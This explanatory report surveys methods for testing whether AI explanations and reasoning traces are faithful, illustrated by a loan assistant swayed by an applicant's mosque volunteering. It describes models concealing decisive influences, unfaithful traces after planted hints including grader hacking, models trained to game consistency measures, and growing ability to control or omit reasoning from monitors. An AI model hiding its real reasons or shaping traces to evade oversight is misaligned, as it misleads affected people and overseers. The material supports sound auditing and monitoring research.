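An applicant can write "I missed a payment in March" or "my March payment was late", and the scores assigned to parts of the input may change even if the recommendation doesn't. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) measured a similar effect in a method for finding which turns of a conversation led a model to give an unsafe answer. Rewording the user's turns lowered the method's F1 score from 61.9 to 46.9. F1 combines the share of flagged turns that were responsible with the share of responsible turns that were flagged.

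The tester can reword each application several times, keep the versions that produce the same recommendation, and report how often the same field ranks first. Five versions at 440 calls each would take 2,200 calls per application.

Scores for how much each part of a prompt mattered can be stable and still be wrong. In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) repeated, reworded and reordered passages given to GPT-2, a small, old model, while keeping its answers the same. Across 20 examples, scores from removing parts of the prompt kept nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.81). But in one case this method gave 92% of the credit to the question, because the model could hardly give the answer without being asked. The bank can avoid this by leaving its instructions to the assistant in place and scoring only what the applicant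 supplied.

Repeated information causes a different error. If an applicant's income appears on both the form and a bank statement, and either is enough for the assistant, leave-one-out gives both a score of zero. Shapley values split the credit between them, so each copy looks half as important as income really is. Treating both copies as one part fixes this, but only if someone has identified them.

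### What current software offers

Only some attribution software tests the scores it computes. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit that computes scores with eight methods and tests them for faithfulness, plausibility and complexity. In a trial on movie reviews, DeepLIFT, a gradient-based method, did best on faithfulness, integrated gradients gave the simplest explanations, and SHAP came closest to the words people had highlighted. The toolkit handles only text classifiers. Its faithfulness measures include soft comprehensiveness and sufficiency, so they may have the fault Huang and Chan found.

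IBM's ICX360 is the most useful option for a bank that can only send applications and read answers. Its MExGen method scores paragraphs or sentences first, then divides only the important ones into smaller parts, so it needs fewer runs. In its developers' tests on three older models, MExGen outperformed versions of SHAP and LIME, another method based on altering the input. ICX360's CELL method looks for a small edit to the prompt that changes the answer in a chosen way, such as making it contradict the original. For the loan assistant, CELL could produce a counterfactual, such as a covering letter that gets "approve" when the line about the mosque is removed, but not a score for every field.

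| Software | What it explains | Tests of the scores | Black-box access enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalxNLP | Text classifiers | Faithfulness, plausibility and complexity | No, five of its eight methods use gradients |
| xai_evals | Models for tables and images, not text | Faithfulness, comprehensiveness, sufficiency and others | Not designed for language models |
| Inseq | Generated text, one token at a time | None built in | No |
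| Captum | Generated text and many other models | Two measures, infidelity and sensitivity | No, needs at least token probabilities |
| ICX360 | Phrases or sentences of generated text | Removes parts in order of score and tracks the output | Yes for MExGen and CELL; its third method, Token Highlighter, needs gradients |

A bank with a short form may not need any of these packages. A tester with black-box access can compute leave-one-out scores, Shapley values for a few fields, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, as long as they can run the assistant enough times to estimate how often it recommends "refer".

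## Testing the reasons a model gives in words

An applicant who asks why the bank refused her will usually get a sentence or two, probably written by a language model, rather than attribution scores. Most tests of such self-explanations suit reasons the model writes after its recommendation. A reason it writes beforehand may also influence the recommendation, so other tests are needed.

### Changing a factor and reading the reason

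*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the counterfactual test for self-explanations. The tester inserts a word or phrase into the input and runs the model again. If the answer changes but the new explanation doesn't mention the insertion, the test counts the explanation as unfaithful. Sun points out that the tester learns nothing about the explanation if the answer stays the same.

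In one example, the testers gave the model a description of a man in a black suit playing an instrument and asked whether it supported the statement "A tall person in a suit", contradicted it, or did neither. The model answered "neither". When the testers changed "a suit" to "a blue suit", the model answered that the statement contradicted the description. That answer is sensible, but the model's explanation, "A man is not a tall person", didn't mention the suit's colour.

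Atanasova and colleagues tested four versions of T5-base, a small model, on three tasks. For one version, their insertions changed the answer on 67% of items in the sentence-comparison task. The explanation left out the insertion in 55% of those cases, which is 37% of all items. A vendor could report either figure as the rate of unfaithfulness, so an assessor should ask whether it is a share of all items or only of those whose answers changed. The rate also tends to rise with the number of insertions tried. Atanasova and colleagues tried 16 random insertions per item and 16 from a model trained to change the answer, while *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) used 20, so the two papers' rates are not comparable.

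To run this test on the loan assistant, a tester could take an application that gets "approve", add a line about volunteering at a mosque and run the new version 20 times. If all 20 runs return "refer" and every reason cites only the 41% debt ratio, the explanation fails every time. The tester should also try a line about a gardening club instead, to check that the assistant isn't reacting to any extra text.

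One objection is that an insertion can affect the answer indirectly. The line about the mosque might make the assistant judge the debt ratio more harshly, and then the sentence about debt would be partly true. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but still expect the explanation to mention the insertion, because it changed the answer. That is the right standard for an applicant who suspects discrimination.

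Scoring causes more trouble in practice. Software usually searches the explanation for the inserted word, so it would miss "religious involvement" as a reference to the mosque and count "her volunteering played no part" as a mention. Atanasova and colleagues read 800 explanations and found no paraphrases. But a modern chatbot rewords much more freely than T5-base, so someone should read a sample of its explanations.

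They also devised a test that builds a new input from the reasons in the explanation. The bank could give the assistant an application that states a 41% debt ratio and has "not provided" in every other field. If the assistant approves it, the stated reason was not enough to produce "refer". On a task where the model had to pick the sentence that contradicts common sense, up to 40% of explanations failed this test. The test needs special rules for each task, and the researchers couldn't construct it for their third dataset.

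A tester can also ask the model what would change its answer. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) has models edit an input so that their own answer changes, then checks whether the answer does change, how small the edit is, and whether the edit involves the evidence people had marked as relevant. The size of the edit matters because a model could change almost any answer by rewriting the whole input.

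Models are often wrong about which edits to an input would change their own answers. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The models' edits changed their answers in 64% to 67% of cases when the task was comparing sentences, but in only 31% to 38% when it was sorting news articles. A bank that tells applicants what to change should therefore run each suggestion through the assistant, to check that it changes the answer, before sending it.

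### Explanations that mention everything

An explanation that copies the entire application would always pass the counterfactual test, because it would contain the inserted words. In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) identified this loophole and also objected that the test ignores how far an insertion moves the probabilities. The test treats a rise in an answer's probability from 49% to 51% as decisive but disregards a rise from 1% to 49%.

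Their correlational counterfactual test measures the impact of each insertion by the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

P(y) and Q(y) are the probabilities of answer y before and after the insertion. With only two possible answers, the impact is the change in the probability of "refer". The score is the correlation between an insertion's impact and whether the explanation mentions it. A score of 0 means the mentions carry no information about impact, and higher scores mean the explanations mention influential insertions more often than those with little impact.

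This reversed one of the original test's results. When an insertion changed the answer of Llama 2 70B, the explanation left it out 24% of the time on common-sense questions and 29% of the time on sentence comparison. The explanations for the common-sense questions therefore looked more faithful on the original test, but they tended to repeat much of the question, including insertions that made no difference. The correlation was 0.08 for common-sense questions, compared with 0.41 for sentence comparison.

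The correlational test requires token probabilities, which some vendors withhold. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, found that a version using only the answers accounts for 92% of the variation in the original scores. Its formula is

φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

Among edits that changed the answer, a is the number the explanation mentioned and c is the number it didn't. b and d are the corresponding counts for edits that left the answer unchanged.

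Suppose the bank makes 1,000 edits to applications and 20 of them change the recommendation. When the assistant is told to give detailed reasons, it mentions 15 of those 20 edits and 98 of the other 980, so φ is 0.29. When it is told to give brief reasons, it mentions 8 of the 20 and 10 of the 980, and φ rises to 0.41. The brief reasons score better, although they leave out 12 real influences instead of 5, because unnecessary mentions lower φ sharply when few edits matter. Edits that matter are rare in real tests too. On one task, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen2.5-72B's answer.

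To deal with this, Siegel and colleagues proposed a measure called F-AUROC. The tester requests explanations of several lengths, plots the share of real influences mentioned against the share of harmless edits mentioned, and measures the area under the curve. A model scores 0.5 if its mentions are unrelated to impact and 1 if it is perfect. The loan assistant's two settings together would score 0.84. The score is useful for comparing models, but an auditor looking for discrimination should also ask for the list of influences that the explanations left out.

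The list may include factors that people would not expect. In one test, the 2025 study added the word "greyish" before "building" in a description of a man sweeping the ground. Qwen2.5-72B's probability of answering that the man was outdoors rose from 0.2% to 94%. The model's explanation cited the sweeping but not the color. A tester who tried only factors that seem important to people would have missed this.

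### From words to concepts

A bank is usually more interested in the effect of religion or employment history than in the effect of one adjective. Matton tests such concepts directly. A second language model lists the concepts in each question and writes new versions in which it replaces or removes one of them. The model under test answers every version 50 times. The causal effect of a concept C on the answers to question x is

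CE(x, C) = average over the changed versions x′ of D_KL(P(answer | x′) ‖ P(answer | x))

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the distribution of answers moves, and is 0 if it doesn't move. The tester then finds the share of explanations that imply the concept mattered. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the divergence and this share across all the concepts.

For the loan assistant, a tester could use a simpler measure of effect, the change in the share of "refer" recommendations. The results might look like this:

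| Concept | Change in share of "refer" | Share of explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Volunteering at a mosque | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Length of employment | 0.00 | 0.40 |

The correlation is 0.02, so the explanations are poor overall. The individual rows are more informative because they show that the assistant doesn't mention the mosque and falsely cites length of employment.

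Matton's scores on questions designed to expose social bias were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. The models' scores on medical exam questions were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, respectively. Each task had only 30 questions and the margins of error were wide, so the ranking is uncertain. The ranking could also mislead a buyer, since GPT-3.5 had the highest scores but its explanations concealed social bias more often than GPT-4o's.

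GPT-4o's explanations more often hid the effect of what were probably safety measures. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale, and asked which was incompetent. GPT-4o declined to choose, saying the question was ambiguous. When Matton removed the mention of the men's wealth, the question was just as ambiguous, but GPT-4o often chose one of them. In a medical case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations never mentioned the patient's mental state on arrival, though it had the largest effect on the model's answers. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had less than a quarter as much effect.

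The method requires many runs. An application with ten concepts and two changed versions of each would take 1,050 runs, 50 for the original and 50 for each changed version. Matton reduces the number needed by pooling results across questions, which assumes that similar concepts have effects of similar size. The second language model sometimes makes mistakes when it edits a question. The method also has trouble with correlated concepts, such as income and postcode, because changing one may leave the other as a clue to the original value.

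### Predicting the model's other answers

An explanation can also help someone predict what the model will do next. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) measures this by giving a reader an input, the model's answer and its explanation. The reader then predicts the model's answers to related inputs, or says that the explanation gives no basis for a prediction. Precision is the share of predictions that are right, and generality is the variety of inputs for which the reader can make one. If the loan assistant writes that it refers applicants whose debt payments exceed 40% of income, a reader can predict its response to many other applications, but can predict very little if it writes that the application "raises some concerns".

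High precision may not be due to the explanation, however. If the assistant refers 80% of similar applications, a reader who always predicts "refer" will be right 80% of the time without reading a word of it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore compare predictions made with and without the explanation:

Normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

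Suppose a predictor gets 140 of 200 loan applications right without the explanations and 155 right with them. Accuracy rises from 70% to 77.5%, so the gain is 0.075 / 0.30 = 0.25, which means the explanations removed a quarter of the errors.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most cases came from real tables of data on topics such as heart disease, income and staff turnover, and the two cases in a pair usually differed in one or two features. Five language models, some of them among the 18, made the predictions. Every tested model's explanations improved the predictions, with gains of 11% to 37%.

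This is good evidence against dismissing self-explanations altogether, but little of the benefit depends on a model's knowledge of itself. Replacing each explanation with one by a different model that had given the same answer reduced the gain by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, for example, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. The outside model has no access to the first model's internal workings, yet its explanations provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. The difference was statistically clear in all five model families, so the models do seem to have some knowledge of their own decisions.

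Some explanations also made predictions worse. Across the models whose rates the paper lists, 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight, killing four men, instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. It swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

The average gain can therefore be good even when the explanations have a serious fault. If only 10 of the bank's 200 pairs differ in religion, the explanations could mislead the predictor on all 10 and still produce a good gain on the whole set. The bank should include enough pairs that differ in each protected characteristic and calculate the gain separately for each characteristic. Random variation between runs also limits the gain, because no explanation can help anyone predict it. For Qwen3-32B, the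 measured gain was 36%, and even a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have achieved only 78%.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that self-explanations improved predictions by both human participants and language models, though the size of the effect depended on how the researchers constructed the related questions. The human participants also became more confident, which is a risk when an explanation is misleading.

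Readers' predictions are harder to score when the model's output is free text. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) splits what the reader expects into single pieces of information and checks whether each appears in the model's output. Mayne and colleagues still consider free text an open problem for their measure. The bank can avoid this problem by having readers predict only "approve" or "refer".

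### Comparing the sources of the answer and the explanation

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, proposed a test called CC-SHAP, which requires no inserted words. It uses Shapley values to find how much each part of the input contributed to the answer, does the same for every token of the explanation, and averages the results over the explanation. Each contribution is divided by the total size of all contributions, so that the two sets are on the same scale. The score is the cosine similarity of the two sets, which runs from −1 to 1:

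CC-SHAP = Σ aⱼeⱼ / (√Σ aⱼ² × √Σ eⱼ²)

Here aⱼ is the contribution of part j to the answer and eⱼ is its contribution to the explanation. Suppose the mosque contributes 0.6 to "refer", the debt ratio 0.3 and length of employment 0.1, while their contributions to the explanation are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The score is 0.58, which sounds moderately good even though the most important factor for the answer was the least important for the explanation. A rank correlation, which compares only the order of the factors, gives −0.5. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that rank correlation separated better explanations from worse ones more clearly.

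CC-SHAP requires token probabilities and took about four minutes per example. It also averages over tokens, so an explanation that names the decisive factor might still score low. For example, an explanation could contain 50 words about the debt ratio, then add "and because she volunteers at a mosque". If her volunteering was the decisive factor, the score might be low because the debt ratio would dominate the average.

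Parcalabescu and Frank argue that CC-SHAP and all the earlier tests measure only self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs fit together, and not faithfulness. A model might use one internal process to choose an answer and another to write the explanation, and the two could agree without the explanation describing how the model chose the answer. They conclude that nobody can judge faithfulness without examining a model's internal workings, and that even then it is unclear how similar the two processes would have to be.

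Passing such a test does not prove that an explanation is faithful, but failing one can be strong evidence that it is not, at least where the tester changed the input. If adding the line about the mosque reliably changes "approve" to "refer", an explanation that leaves it out is incomplete, regardless of what happened inside the model. A low CC-SHAP score is weaker evidence, because the input words needed to write an explanation may differ from those that decided the answer.

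The tests also give conflicting results. Parcalabescu and Frank ran CC-SHAP and the earlier tests on 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. On sentence comparison, the share of Llama 2 7B's explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) also found substantial disagreement between two more recent measures. A figure such as "65% faithful" therefore means little without the name of the test.

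### Model size, compression and training

Studies disagree on whether larger models explain themselves more faithfully.

| Study | Test and models | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|
| Siegel and colleagues (2025) | Inserted words; 75 models, most of them with published weights | Larger models in each family scored higher |
| Mayne and colleagues | Predicting answers to related cases; 18 models | Scores rose with size in Qwen 3 and tended to rise in Gemma 3, with no clear trend among commercial models |
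| Parcalabescu and Frank | CC-SHAP and earlier tests; 11 models with up to 40 billion parameters | No clear trend |
| Matton | Changed concepts; three commercial models | The least advanced model scored highest |

The choice of tasks may explain part of the disagreement. Siegel and colleagues used common-sense questions, and they note that an accurate model's real reason for answering such a question is probably also the one that sounds best. With Matton's social-bias questions and the bank's applications, the real reason can be one that people would disapprove of. Mayne and colleagues found an average gain of 43% for predicting diabetes but 6% for moral dilemmas. Yet when their models predicted people's incomes, changes in race, sex or age did not make misleading explanations more common. These results give the bank no reason to assume that a bigger model's explanations will more reliably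 mention the influence of religion, particularly since Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on loan decisions and found, in every one, influences that the explanations left out.

A bank that runs its own model may compress it by quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory. Wang and colleagues compared full and compressed versions of six Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using three compression techniques. The quality of explanations fell by up to 4.4% and their faithfulness by up to 3.9%, though faithfulness fell less in larger models. In a study with 48 participants, ratings of trustworthiness and coherence fell by up to 8.5%. Language models used as judges did not reliably detect the decline. The losses were modest but varied considerably between cases, and no technique was best throughout, so the bank should test the compressed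 version it intends to use.

Training can raise consistency scores. Admoni and colleagues collected more than 85,000 answers from two small Llama models, with about five explanations for each, and compared the parts of the question that influenced each answer with those that influenced its explanations. Explanations of the same answer varied widely in consistency. For the larger model on common-sense questions, the average rank correlation was 0.32 for the best of the five and 0.05 for the worst. One well-chosen explanation from a vendor therefore gives an auditor very little evidence. Explanations of correct answers were not noticeably more consistent than explanations of wrong ones.

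The researchers then trained the models to prefer the most consistent explanation of each answer to the least consistent. Consistency scores improved without any loss of accuracy. The improvement carried over to other sets of questions but not to a different attribution method, which suggests that the models had learned to satisfy one measure of consistency. Siegel and colleagues warn of a worse outcome, in which a model rewarded for both faithfulness scores and human approval learns to give faithful explanations except where people would disapprove of the real reason. If a vendor has trained a model for "faithful explanations", an assessor should therefore test it on sensitive cases and with a method the vendor did not use.

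### Putting a conventional model's reasons into words

A language model's reasons are easier to check if it only describes the result of a conventional credit model. Pan, Meng and Suk (2026), in *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, instead trained a language model with about two billion parameters to reproduce both a conventional model's estimates and the breakdown of what contributed to them. The estimates were of how much advanced mathematics courses increase students' chances of going to college. The language model's explanations passed a check against the breakdown 98.8% of the time and contained no invented figures.

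That result shows that the explanations matched the conventional model's reasons. When the language model makes the estimates itself, a tester still has to check whether it uses the same reasons. Pan and colleagues also found that when the original model's estimates were poor, the language model reproduced the errors in equally fluent prose. Explanations need checking even when the language model only describes the figures. Pan and colleagues cite an audit of credit-scoring explanations in which language models sometimes reversed the direction of a factor's effect, despite careful instructions. An applicant could then read that her long employment counted against her when it had counted in her favor.

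## Testing the reasoning a model writes before it answers

Before recommending "refer", the loan assistant may write several hundred words listing the applicant's debts, adding them up and comparing the total with her income. This reasoning trace can influence the recommendation, unlike a reason requested afterwards.

The model does a limited amount of computation for each token. A long calculation usually exceeds that limit, so the model has to write down intermediate results and use them later. A simple judgment may well fit within it, in which case the model can choose "refer" before it writes anything. In both cases the trace contains only the words, not the computation that chose them.

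*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways a model's written reasoning can fail to match its computation. The reasoning may justify an answer the model had already reached. The model may need the extra tokens to reach its answer, even though their wording doesn't describe what it computed. Or the wording may carry information that a human reader can't see. Each failure needs a different test.

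### Planting a cue

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) introduced the best-known test. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions along with a cue that favored one option. In one version, the worked examples in the prompt all had "A" as the correct answer. In another, the user suggested an answer. The cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, and the models wrote plausible reasoning for the wrong answers. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported such answers, and only one mentioned the cue.

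Those models reasoned step by step because the prompt told them to. Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to write long traces before answering, and Anthropic tested two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). It planted six types of hint:

- a remark that an expert favors a certain answer (sycophancy)
- an earlier reply, attributed to the model, that gives that answer (consistency)
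- a mark beside the correct option in each worked example (visual pattern)
- the answer in data attached to the question (metadata)
- the answer in the code that will grade the response (grader hacking)
- a message offering an answer obtained through unauthorized access (unethical information)

The researchers ran each question with and without the hint, kept the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, and checked the trace for an acknowledgement that the model had used the hint. They found one in an average of 25% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces and 39% of DeepSeek-R1's. For the last two types of hint, where an accurate trace would reveal misconduct, the figures were 20% and 29%.

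Some answers switch by chance, so a tester should not expect their traces to cite the hint as the reason. Suppose a tester asks 100 questions with four options each. With the hint, 12 answers switch to the hinted option and four switch to one of the two remaining options, or about two per option. Chance therefore probably explains about two of the 12 switches. If three of the 12 traces mention the hint, the raw rate is 25%. After excluding the two chance switches, the corrected rate is 3 out of 10, or 30%. Anthropic made a correction of this kind. A vendor's report should state whether its figure includes one.

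Two models are a small sample, but *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 reasoning models with published weights, using 498 questions and the same six types of hint. The models came from nine families and had between 7 billion and 685 billion parameters. Young concludes that faithfulness varies with a model's architecture, its training and the type of hint. The bank therefore can't assume that a faithfulness rate measured with exam questions and planted answers would hold when religion influences a loan decision.

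Unfaithful traces also occur when nobody plants a cue. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether the second is longer than the first. Sometimes a model consistently answered "yes" to both and wrote a sensible argument each time. This happened with 13% of pairs for GPT-4o mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. The contradiction shows that at least one argument was not the real basis for the answer, but not what the real basis was.

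The low rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet may not carry over to lending. Reversed comparisons have a correct answer that careful reasoning can find, but a model can argue for either decision on a borderline loan application, as the same researchers' loan experiment showed.

### Shortening or changing the trace

While a cue test changes the question, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) describes tests that change the trace. One test cuts the trace off after each sentence in turn and makes the model answer immediately. Others insert a mistake and let the model continue from there, reword the trace, or replace it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same when most of the trace is missing, the model probably didn't need the missing part.

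The results depended heavily on the task. Cutting the trace often changed the model's answers to algebra problems but rarely changed its answers to easy science questions. Rewording the trace made little difference to accuracy, so the researchers found no sign of information hidden in the exact wording. Replacing the trace with filler didn't help the model, which suggests that the benefit came from the trace's content and not just from the extra computation.

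Suppose the loan assistant recommends "refer" in 20 of 20 runs when it writes its full trace and in 19 of 20 when it has to answer immediately. The trace made almost no difference to this decision, so an auditor shouldn't present it as the way the assistant reached the decision.

Now suppose the assistant recommends "refer" in only 8 of 20 runs without the trace. The trace matters, but it may still be incomplete. The line about the mosque could lead the assistant to write that a 41% debt ratio is "insurmountable", and that word could then lead to "refer". Every sentence about debt would have influenced the decision, but the trace would still leave out why the assistant treated the debt so harshly.

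Something similar happens in real models. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports that two small models, Gemma-4-E4B and Qwen3-4B, sometimes gave the hinted answer to multiple-choice questions only when they wrote a trace, so not all of their traces can have been justifications for answers already chosen. The bank therefore needs to change the application as well as the trace.

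The result of inserting a mistake can also be hard to interpret. If a tester changes "41%" to "21%" in the middle of the trace and the assistant still recommends "refer", the figure may not have mattered, or the assistant may have recalculated it from the application. The tester should read the rest of the trace for a correction before scoring the result, although the trace won't show a correction the assistant made without writing it down.

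### Is a trace an explanation?

Barez and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a trace is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy account of a model's decision. A model processes many pieces of information in parallel, while a trace presents steps one at a time, so the trace at best simplifies the model's processing. They also cite models that make an error in the trace but still reach the correct answer without writing a correction. They want researchers to check traces against causal evidence, including evidence from inside the model, before anyone relies on them in fields such as medicine and law.

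In 2025, METR replied to the hint studies with a post entitled *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"*. It argued mainly that the hints had been too easy. A model can copy a planted answer without any reasoning, so it does not need to mention the hint. METR made the hints harder, so that using one required a calculation too long for the model to do without writing it out. The traces then almost always showed that the model had used the hint.

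*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several leading developers and institutes, makes a related case for using traces to oversee AI systems. The researchers argue that models have to write out their reasoning when a task is hard enough, and often do so even when they don't have to. A reader could therefore catch a plan to misbehave, although some misbehavior would go unnoticed. They also warn that changes in how developers train or design models could remove this advantage.

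Much of this dispute is about what people want to use a trace for. Someone supervising an AI agent wants to know whether it is planning something harmful, and a harmful plan with many steps will probably leave signs in the trace. The refused applicant, by contrast, wants to know everything that decided her case. A model can use the line about the mosque without doing any calculation, so METR's reassuring result doesn't cover it. For a single loan decision, Barez and colleagues seem right that the trace needs checking against other evidence before the bank calls it an explanation.

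### From faithfulness to monitorability

Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) reports that when its safety team made monitoring a priority a couple of years earlier, the prevailing opinion the team heard was that traces were unfaithful. Many researchers have since turned to the narrower question of whether someone who reads the trace can tell a particular thing about the model's behavior. They call this monitorability. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines the word more broadly, as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence as well as its trace.

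A monitorability test needs a monitor, usually a second language model, and a yes-or-no question whose answer the tester already knows. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, uses three kinds of question:

- Intervention: did a change the tester made, such as adding a hint, influence the answer?
- Process: which steps did the model take, on a problem that has only a few possible solutions?
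- Outcome property: does the output have a certain property, such as code that cheats its tests?

OpenAI scores the monitor with a measure called g-mean², which combines the true positive rate (the share of "yes" cases the monitor identifies) with the true negative rate (the share of "no" cases it identifies). The g-mean is the square root of their product, so

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

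Suppose the bank has 200 applications that mention religion, and repeated runs with and without the mention show that the mention affected the recommendation in 50. A monitor reads the traces and correctly answers "yes" for 30 of the 50 and "no" for 135 of the other 150. The rates are 0.60 and 0.90, so g-mean², their product, is 0.54. A monitor that always answered "no" would be right 75% of the time but score 0, and one that guessed at random with even odds would average about 0.25.

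OpenAI doesn't report an intervention result if fewer than 10% of the items show a detectable effect, or an outcome result if there are fewer than three positive cases. Likewise, a bank that finds only two applications affected by religion should describe the two cases instead of calculating a rate.

OpenAI also varies what the monitor can see. One version gets the prompt and the trace, another gets the prompt and the model's actions and final answer, and a third gets everything. Monitors that could read the trace did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers, and scores generally rose as traces got longer. This is good evidence that traces contain useful information, though hint tests show they often leave things out.

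The score depends on the monitor as well as the model. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines monitorability as a property of the tested model alone, but measuring it requires a monitor. When OpenAI examined individual errors, it found that the monitor had caused several of them. For instance, the monitor failed to track whether a user gave approval before or after the model ran some code. An assessor who gets a low score should read some of the missed cases before attributing the score to the trace.

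Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, used an approach that doesn't require a known answer. They had a language model rate traces for legibility, meaning whether a person can follow them, and coverage, meaning whether they contain all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. Several leading models of the time received high ratings on hard benchmarks. These ratings are easy to produce, but the loan assistant could get full marks for the trace "Debt payments are 41% of income, the limit is 40%, so refer," because a person could reach the same recommendation from it, whatever role the mosque played. Emmons and colleagues say that their method can't replace tests of models that try to evade oversight.

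### Results for current models

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was harder to monitor through its reasoning traces than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial" in the system card. Most of the gap was because Astra wrote shorter traces, some of them empty or nearly empty, which often left out the evidence the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared traces of similar length, the gap narrowed for longer ones.

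In two of the tests, Astra did worse even with long traces. One of them, a set of health questions about a patient's opinion, closely resembles the loan assistant problem. OpenAI's intervention shifted Astra's answers, but the trace gave a rationale that looked unrelated to the intervention. Yet Astra's final answers to these questions mentioned the intervention more often than its predecessor's did. An assessor should therefore score the trace and the final answer separately, because either may mention an influence that the other omits.

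OpenAI also measures controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about what its trace should look like, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding certain words. A model that can do this could in principle also keep a real reason for its answer out of its trace. In March, OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. Six months later, the Astra card reported that controllability had risen sharply. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%.

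These tests instruct the model to shape its trace, so they measure whether it can do so, not how often it does so unprompted. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra can use unrelated text to hide the reasoning that a hard task requires. This finding is less reassuring for simple decisions, which may need no written reasoning.

The range of such decisions is growing. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra can solve, without written working, math problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes. The limit for models the institute tested earlier was about six minutes. Math problems and loan applications are hard to compare, but it would be unwise to assume that a model of this kind needs its trace to decide between "approve" and "refer". The institute's own paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*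 (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than its researchers expected.

Other developers report more mixed results. Davies and Bearman reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. Anthropic's audits kept finding unfaithful reasoning, though less of it in more powerful models. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging" to monitor than its earlier models but said its reasoning traces remained legible and informative. At equal trace length, Argon was no better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at controlling its traces.

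A buyer can't rank the three companies on this evidence because each defines and measures these properties differently. None of them publishes faithfulness tests covering all three kinds of mismatch. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to build standard evaluations, publish the results and limitations in system cards, and consider monitorability when deciding whether to train or release a model (TNW, 2026).

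### Length, scale and training

OpenAI found that longer traces are easier to monitor, while in Anthropic's hint study the traces that did not mention the hint were longer on average than those that did. Both findings can hold because OpenAI varied how much reasoning the model was set to do, while Anthropic compared traces written at the same setting. More reasoning can make a model easier to monitor overall, even though a long trace on a particular question may mean the model is constructing an elaborate justification. The bank should test the assistant at the reasoning setting it will use in practice, since a vendor's results at a higher setting may look better.

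Larger models are mostly harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models' answers depended less on that reasoning in most of the tasks they tested. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this kind of independence to perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Models with lower perplexity after initial training can do more without written reasoning, and some architectural changes have the same effect. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link and asks developers to publish figures for both.

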